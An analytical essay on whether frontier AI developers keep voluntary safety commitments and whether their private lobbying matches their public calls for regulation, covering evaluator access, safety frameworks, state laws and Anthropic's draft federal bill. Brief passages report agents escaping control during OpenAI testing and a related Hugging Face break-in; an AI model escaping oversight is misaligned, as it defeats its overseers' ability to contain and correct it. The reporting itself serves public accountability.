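Anthropic announced that withdrawal publicly. Most failures to keep a commitment are less open, because the developer worded the commitment loosely or because evidence of a breach stays inside the company. A poor record is a reason to doubt that a developer will restrain itself, but it doesn't show that the developer's demands are insincere, since a company that expects to break its promises under competitive pressure may have more reason to want a law.

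### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on safety. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in 2024, but xAI never joined.

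*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) converts the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

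The 16 companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Meta scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits their company scores, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government.

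The scores mainly measure how well companies document their conduct, and on average the companies could document only about half of what they had promised. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. A high score is also weak evidence of restraint. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models of that kind. OpenAI ranked first although it had dissolved its best-known safety team in 2024.

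### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below their thresholds.

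The best available checks cover what companies wrote rather than what they did. METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, so about 60% of the 20 signatories had one. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, later scored those 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so the deadline didn't test them. Meta published its framework a week before the deadline.

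xAI published only a draft, which applied to future models. It promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May 2025, but the day passed without any word from the company. It released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, on 9 July and published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra in August 2026 was the closest thing to a test, and the company followed its framework while already rewriting it.

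### Promises that became expensive

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

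OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups, which explains the end of the team but not the missing compute. The company could still have honored the pledge, since more than three of the four years remained, but it has apparently never published figures that would show whether it did. *Fortune*'s sources weren't sure whether the pledge meant equal shares each year or most of the compute at the end. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. If OpenAI's compute later grew tenfold, the whole pledge would equal only 2% of the new total.

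When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy required it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Anthropic would now delay development only if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

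Anthropic didn't technically break the pledge, because it had never promised to leave the policy unchanged, but for anyone relying on the pause, cancelling the pledge was little different from breaking it. The company had already changed the policy in May 2025, when it narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing the first model the standard applied to.

The 2024 version of the policy also had an exception. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then acknowledge how great the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. So when Anthropic asked for binding rules in June 2026, four months after dropping the pledge, it was doing roughly what it had said it would do if it could not keep holding back alone. That is some evidence of conditional intent and evidence against unconditional intent. The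 pledge had sounded unconditional, and Anthropic dropped it before keeping it required any sacrifice. The six-week training delay it announced in November shows that it can still hold back without a pledge.

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish safety reports on significant new models. In Seoul, it promised public transparency about how it managed their risks, but with no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety document 22 days later, on 16 April. It explained that the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Neither side could prove its case because the commitment didn't specify whether experimental releases counted.

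### The evaluator pledges

Amodei and Altman both promised on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators, so their conduct since is unusually easy to compare. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised them "employee-like access", and OpenAI added days later that they should have "editorial independence". That month OpenAI also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing began. This condition was already narrower than Altman's promise, because an evaluator with employee-like access could follow evidence beyond an agreed scope.

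The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, based on two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over publication. They feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

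Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Even a sincere developer can be expected to bargain over secrets, because a detail that helps outsiders judge a model's danger may also help a rival build such a model. But if the report is right, neither company at first offered what it had promised three weeks earlier.

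The evaluators had some bargaining power, because a developer that had publicly promised independence would have been embarrassed if the best-known evaluators had publicly refused its terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set minimum conditions for such evaluations. On 14 October, METR published proposals that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about redactions.

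### What Anthropic and OpenAI granted

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's promise. CNA reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. Apollo published its terms in the most detail, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length.

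| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices | Two reports, which may use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
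| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable; Apollo can explain what the redactions do to its conclusions |
| Duration | CNA mentions no end date | Four months |

OpenAI's other agreements are also limited to particular jobs. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

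The rules on talking to staff depart most clearly from Altman's words. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees who think a safety test is misleading are likely to say so first on Slack, or privately to someone they trust. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

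Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible groups and gave them useful work without being forced to, but he concludes that this isn't what Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the program as a way of meeting the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge of 12 September. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among its four measures but doesn't specify how to carry out the reviews. Trump has called it "morally binding", though it is voluntary. A developer that has made a strong promise and then a weak one can keep only the weak one and hope that people forget the strong one.

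Anthropic has kept its promise more fully, but only with METR. Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, has the lowest tier, which requires Anthropic's approval to publish. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before the two had worked out the terms, and the partnership was still at an early stage in October. Amodei's phrase "without editorial control" therefore described only one of Anthropic's three arrangements. Google, Meta and xAI made no comparable pledge beyond signing the accord.

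### METR's report from inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after studying internal data and interviewing staff for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work had started well before the evaluator pledge and was separate from it. METR's report therefore doesn't test the October terms, but it is the best evidence so far of what happens when an outsider gets deep access to a developer.

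According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, based on benchmark scores that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. It also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

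That finding bears on a published commitment because Anthropic offered risk reports as part of its replacement for the pause. METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on AI research in the February report and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic had relied on was too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic did publish the reports and let outsiders examine them, but the outsiders twice found them inadequate.

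Anthropic also redacted a good deal of METR's November report. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement because METR accepts no payment for its work, though the companies it evaluates do give it access and free use of models.

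Depending on a developer for access can influence evaluators even when nobody censors them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had been wary of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

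The November report is ambiguous evidence of Anthropic's intent. It came out two weeks before the company's shares began trading, when a company that was only posturing would have had reason to keep METR out. But the news that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before was unlikely to put investors off. The criticism of the August risk report was more awkward for Anthropic, so its willingness to let METR publish that criticism is better evidence that the company accepts outside checks.

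Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the findings with the Responsible Scaling Policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said the company would publish its own account of where it stood. Under the policy, Anthropic makes that judgment, so even an evaluator with excellent access can disagree publicly but can't overrule the company.

### Why some commitments held

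A penalty deters a developer from breaking a commitment only if people are likely to notice the breach and agree that it was one. Precise wording, a date and an outside checker make that more likely. An exit clause makes it less likely, because the developer can say it kept to the terms. A commitment with no checker or no penalty therefore does very little to deter a breach, however well the rest is drafted.

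| Commitment | What outsiders could check | The developer's way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul signatories) | Whether it appeared by February 2025 | None | 12 of 20 had one by March 2025 |
| Publish a finished framework (xAI) | Whether it appeared by 10 May 2025 | None | 102 days late |
| Give superalignment 20% of compute (OpenAI) | Almost nothing | Choosing how to count it | Not delivered, according to people familiar with the team |
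| Pause if safeguards lag (Anthropic) | Some of the company's tests | Rewriting the policy | Withdrawn |
| Slow down at "critical" capabilities (OpenAI) | Some of the company's tests | Judging the model less capable, or rewriting the framework | Kept in August 2026 |
| Admit evaluators with employee-like access (Anthropic) | The terms, which evaluators can describe | Starting with less access | Kept with METR, not yet with others |
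| The same (OpenAI) | The terms, which assessors can describe | Starting with less access | Partly kept |

xAI's broken deadline shows that precise wording and a date aren't enough. They did make the failure impossible to dispute, whereas people can still argue about what OpenAI's 20% meant. But nobody punished xAI, so it lost little by being late.

Evaluators did better because the commitment was made to them, and they had a reason to complain and a public platform. The superalignment team was in a similar position, but its members worked for OpenAI, and the public heard their side only after the team had broken up. Anthropic's pause pledge was made to no one in particular. This suggests that a developer is more likely to keep a promise made to a specific party that can refuse the terms or publicly describe the result.

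The comparison has a serious weakness because the commitments also differed in how demanding they were. Publishing a document takes some staff time, while a developer could lose its lead by giving up a fifth of its compute or pausing its training. Developers kept the easier promises better than the two most demanding ones, and they might have done so whatever the wording. OpenAI's slowdown in August is the main exception, but it came just after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company had other reasons to be careful.

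No commitment in the table carried a legal penalty when the developer made it, so these cases can't show how well a penalty would work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from criminal sentencing software to nuclear-style inspections, and finds that voluntary commitments by frontier developers have the weakest institutional design. One of its criteria is whether a competent body can impose consequences for poor conduct, and hardly any body could until 2026.

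### Laws against broken promises

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these promises enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of their risk assessments, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) specifies that the maximum applies to each violation.

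The law probably does more to expose broken promises than to punish them. It protects whistleblowers and lets them sue if a company retaliates, but its fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so a developer that gained $1 billion by breaking a commitment would have to be fined the maximum for 1,000 separate violations to lose that gain.

The Midas Project, a private watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI violated SB 53, California's AI safety law. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the group says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but released Astra without doing so. California doesn't appear to have collected a penalty from anyone under the law.

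The state has instead turned to older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* identifies two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company can therefore face a lawsuit over a public assurance that it never put in a formal framework.

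The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. The court could count differently, though, and the other remedies are more threatening. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says it is being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

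Fines can be larger under the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion if its turnover continued at the latest quarter's rate for a year. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, also agreed to write and follow a safety framework. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

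Neither SB 53 nor the lawsuit would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps the framework required by the law and its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents. It therefore has no legal duty to keep the promises in the policy, provided that it doesn't mislead anyone about them.

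A commitment to a regulator is harder to abandon than one a developer only publishes. When California attorney general Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI presumably can't change that agreement without California's consent.

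## Whether private requests match public ones

The public rarely learns what a developer asks for when it negotiates with an attorney general or a legislator's staff, though leaks, lawsuits and freedom of information laws sometimes reveal it. A developer gets no public credit for a private request, so it presumably makes one because it wants the result.

### Why a gap reveals more than a match

Suppose a developer publicly asks for a strict law but privately asks for a weaker one. The private request would undermine the strict law, so an outsider should treat the mismatch as strong evidence that the developer doesn't want that law. Matching requests are weaker evidence that it does, especially if an insincere developer expects a leak and makes its private request match its public one. The figures below are invented, and the outsider starts out 50% confident that the developer wants the strict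 law.

| Chance of a leak | Sincere developers that privately ask for less | Insincere developers that privately ask for less | Belief after a gap | Belief after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 14% | 69% |
| High | 5% | 20% | 20% | 54% |

Even sincere developers sometimes ask for less in private than in public. They may be bargaining, or one team may have sent out a text that its colleagues would have rejected. The details help distinguish these cases from insincerity. A developer that is bargaining gives up things the other side wants and gets something in return. If one team sent out a text its colleagues would have rejected, the company's leaders should correct it once they notice. Neither explanation accounts for a clause that weakens the law in a way only the developer wanted.

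### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. A month later, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. His evidence was a paper OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, which *Time* got through a freedom of information request. The Act put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and some legislators wanted to include general-purpose models. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 wasn't a high-risk system in itself, though people could use it for high-risk purposes. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't class all general-purpose models as high-risk, but other technology companies had lobbied for the same result.

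OpenAI's private and public requests differed less than they seem to. OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman's testimony, when ChatGPT didn't yet exist. Altman also criticized the European draft openly. He said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, but took this back within days. The two requests also concerned different rules. Altman wanted licences for powerful future models, while the Act threatened a product OpenAI was already selling.

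OpenAI was therefore asking for strict rules where they would not yet burden it. This pattern is self-serving and a reason to discount the company's general enthusiasm for regulation, but the paper doesn't show that Altman secretly opposed a licensing agency.

### State bills in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic publicly opposed the bill. The company's letters look more like bargaining. In July 2024, it offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a planned state agency and the power to penalize developers before any catastrophe happened. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits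 probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should make such rules. This was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency, but Congress was not close to passing a law, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no law. Two former employees complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it when a bill was proposed. Google and Meta also objected to the bill. Musk supported it, though it would have applied to xAI.

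Anthropic endorsed the weaker SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. The company said it would have preferred a federal law to "a patchwork of state regulations" but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill and instead asked Newsom to let developers meet California's requirements by following European or federal arrangements.

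New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic criticized it as too broad and said its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version in December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support. Support at that point reveals very little, because opposing the law would no longer have achieved anything.

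### Lobbying records and political committees

Federal lobbying reports show how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but usually not which side it took. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported spending about $3 million in 2025, and Meta more than $26 million. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic also spent at least $90,000 in California over a year promoting policies that favour data centres. Data centres would help Anthropic race other AI developers, but Amodei never asked for a limit on building them, so this lobbying doesn't contradict his demands.

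Political donations show which side a donor is on. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group wants one national framework to replace state laws on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

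OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act while its president, Brockman, was funding a campaign against the bill's sponsor, Bores. The donations bought no concession from Bores, so bargaining can't explain this. OpenAI told its staff in February 2026 that it didn't give to political committees like the one he funded, so Brockman's politics may differ from his employer's. But he helps run the company, and it seems more likely that OpenAI's leaders disliked state laws and endorsed this one because they had lost.

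Brockman's donations fit the statement on superintelligence he signed in November 2026 better than one might expect, because the statement didn't call for a law.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift matches Anthropic's public demands, but the company announced it, so it was also good publicity. It put Anthropic in open conflict with a richer group whose position was close to the White House's, which is better evidence of intent. Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees, which back state candidates friendly to the AI industry. This spending is consistent with Meta's public position, since it had made no public demand for strict rules.

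### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In 2025, Anthropic's private lobbying was as strict as its public position. Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on 30 May that the company was lobbying members to vote against the moratorium, and that this had angered White House officials. Six days later, Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times*. He objected that states would be unable to act while the country had "no national policy as a backstop", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The lobbying came before the article and had already annoyed the administration, so this match is fairly good evidence that the company meant what it said publicly.

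On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was offering members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws. The full 37-page text became public three days later. The table compares the draft with the proposal Anthropic published in June and the outline Amodei published on 30 November.

| Subject | June proposal | Draft reported in October | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
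| When the government can block a model | For any of four named risks | For three of those risks, if one is imminent and could cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure over 50 people | When the model is unsafe, or passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards |
| Who decides | The government, with protection against favouritism | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A public agency |
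| Outside checks | Compulsory tests above a computing threshold | Evaluators who register with Commerce and whom developers can pay | Public or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |
| Wait before a new model helps build its successor | None reported | None reported | 60 to 90 days |
| State laws | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the proposal | Override rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Leave states free to go further in most areas |

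Anthropic confirmed the draft the same day. According to Mother Jones, its spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, which the company had been "advocating for with federal and state lawmakers since June". The bill does match those proposals on most of the subjects it covers, but the October list omits one risk, the automation of AI research, which prompted Anthropic's warnings in June and is the target of Amodei's speed limit in November.

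The draft's override of state law is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's June proposal. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bores, who found the draft weaker than that proposal and in places weaker than existing state laws, including on models that a developer uses only internally. He argued that by Anthropic's own June standard, the draft shouldn't have overridden any state law. The draft would also have displaced much of SB 53, the law Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

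Mother Jones criticizes the threshold of $1 billion or 50 people as alarmingly high. Anthropic didn't invent it, though. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that the wording resembles SB 53. But SB 53 uses those figures to define which risks a developer must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when a government can step in.

A negotiating compromise explains the override fairly well. Republicans still controlled Congress in October, the White House wanted to replace state laws, and a company that hoped to get a bill passed before January had to give both a reason to agree. Mowshowitz rejects this defence because the FRONTIER Act, which had sponsors from both parties, was already available. Anthropic seems to have offered more than it needed to, since that bill would originally have blocked only new state duties and Anthropic's draft would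 also have removed existing ones.

The limits on shutting models down were probably Anthropic's own wish rather than a compromise. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft forbids any other federal department or officer to suspend a model. The administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its best models in June and had no obvious reason to want its own power limited. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft requires the judge to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer but lists nothing to weigh against it. He thought passing the bill would leave the country less protected.

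Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to those in the FRONTIER Act. He also suggested that a company that took safety seriously might still want the government's emergency powers to be weak, because a president could use strong ones against a company he disliked. Anthropic had good reason to worry about that in 2026. But it was reluctant to let governments act early even before its quarrel with Trump. In 2024 it objected to letting California penalize developers before a catastrophe.

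Some of the gap may also come from disagreement inside Anthropic. Tech Trenches reports that within days of the leak, one of the company's policy leads said it would change the language on state laws. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. But the spokesperson had defended the draft at first, so it had some official backing. The Democrats' victory on 3 November had also made a stricter bill easier to pass. Public anger, the election and second thoughts would each have led to the same November outline.

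Like any bill, the draft is evidence that Anthropic's public demands are more than posture. Its terms suggest that in October the company put a high value on protecting itself from the executive branch and was willing to trade away state laws it had praised. Tech Trenches treats the leaked draft as a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants from Congress. That was reasonable in October, but the draft was written for a Congress that is about to leave. The next text Anthropic gives to legislators will show whether it asks them for the speed limit it called for in public. By early December, the speed limit had no bill text, sponsor or committee.

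### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share prospectus, is public, but false statements in it carry legal penalties. The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that this makes the prospectus's warnings more meaningful than earlier ones, because talking about existential risk had carried little risk for Anthropic and had helped its brand.

This argument is stronger for facts than for warnings. Investors can sue a company for hiding a danger but seldom sue it for mentioning one that never materialized, so its lawyers have reason to list everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's is still unusually long. It fills 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors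 include blowback from runaway AI*. The equivalent list for SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June under the same rules, took up about 15% of its filing.

Anthropic did delay training, but its prospectus gives only one of Amodei's two reasons, protecting model weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. He added the other, better alignment, in his essay five weeks later. The prospectus, where false statements can be penalized, therefore gives only the reason that also protects Anthropic's revenue. This is only weak evidence against the essay, because Anthropic may have expanded its plans in those five weeks, or the prospectus passage may have left out alignment because it was about theft.

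The two accounts agree on how safety measures could hurt the business. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, also quotes a warning that the company's positions on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The filing also lists "sweeping regulatory responses" to an accident as a danger to the business. The section exists to list what could go wrong, so including regulation there doesn't show that Anthropic privately opposes it or expects no advantage from it.

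Anthropic's S-1 filing is most revealing about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the filing presents this as central to the business plan and says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei then asked Congress for speed limits to prevent the full version of this process. A company with conditional intent could honestly say both. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic will pace itself only if the whole industry does. That matches its public position and is good evidence against unconditional intent. He does find a difference in emphasis, because the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice to avoid it.

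Investors also learned that they will have little say. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Anthropic therefore won't be able to claim that its new shareholders outvoted it if it later abandons its restraint.

### Private messages in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case made public emails and private notes that their writers hadn't expected outsiders to read. Most date from 2015 to 2018, long before the demands of 2026, and each side's lawyers chose the ones that helped their client.

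In June 2015, Altman emailed Musk about starting a laboratory "to create the first general AI". The two had been planning an open letter in favour of regulation. Altman suggested holding it back until the laboratory was running, then releasing it with a remark that he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs for safety". Musk agreed. Altman was clearly managing how the demand would look, but in private he also discussed wanting such constraints, six months before OpenAI existed. That makes it less likely that he invented the idea to protect a business. The email also shows that he wanted both to build general AI first and to have rules, and OpenAI has behaved the same way since.

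The clearest gap between public and private statements concerns openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would share its research widely for the good of all. Three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Musk and the other founders that it should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", and eight years later he sued OpenAI partly for being closed. The gap did not come from negotiation or, judging by Musk's answer, from disagreement. Sutskever had a safety argument for secrecy, but the founders let the public believe openness was a principle while privately regarding it as temporary.

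In notes from 2017 about whether OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a company that seeks profit alongside a social purpose.) In other notes he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. Musk's lawyers treat the notes as proof of deceit, while OpenAI says the lawyers quoted them out of context. The remark about lying can be read in Brockman's favour, as reluctance to make a promise he expected to break. The notes show that money was among his motives, but he may also have been concerned about safety.

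Company filings, not the lawsuit, show a gap in Musk's own record too. He incorporated xAI about two weeks before he called for a six-month moratorium in March 2023. A new company with no model would have lost nothing by the pause and could have used the time to catch up, so he may well have wanted it, at least partly for commercial reasons.

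## What foreign governments can learn from developers' demands

An American court can order a company to hand over its emails, but a foreign government has to rely mostly on essays, press reports and intelligence. Chinese officials who read Amodei's September essay also had more reason to care whether the United States would slow down if China did than whether Amodei meant what he wrote.

### How different readers judge the same evidence

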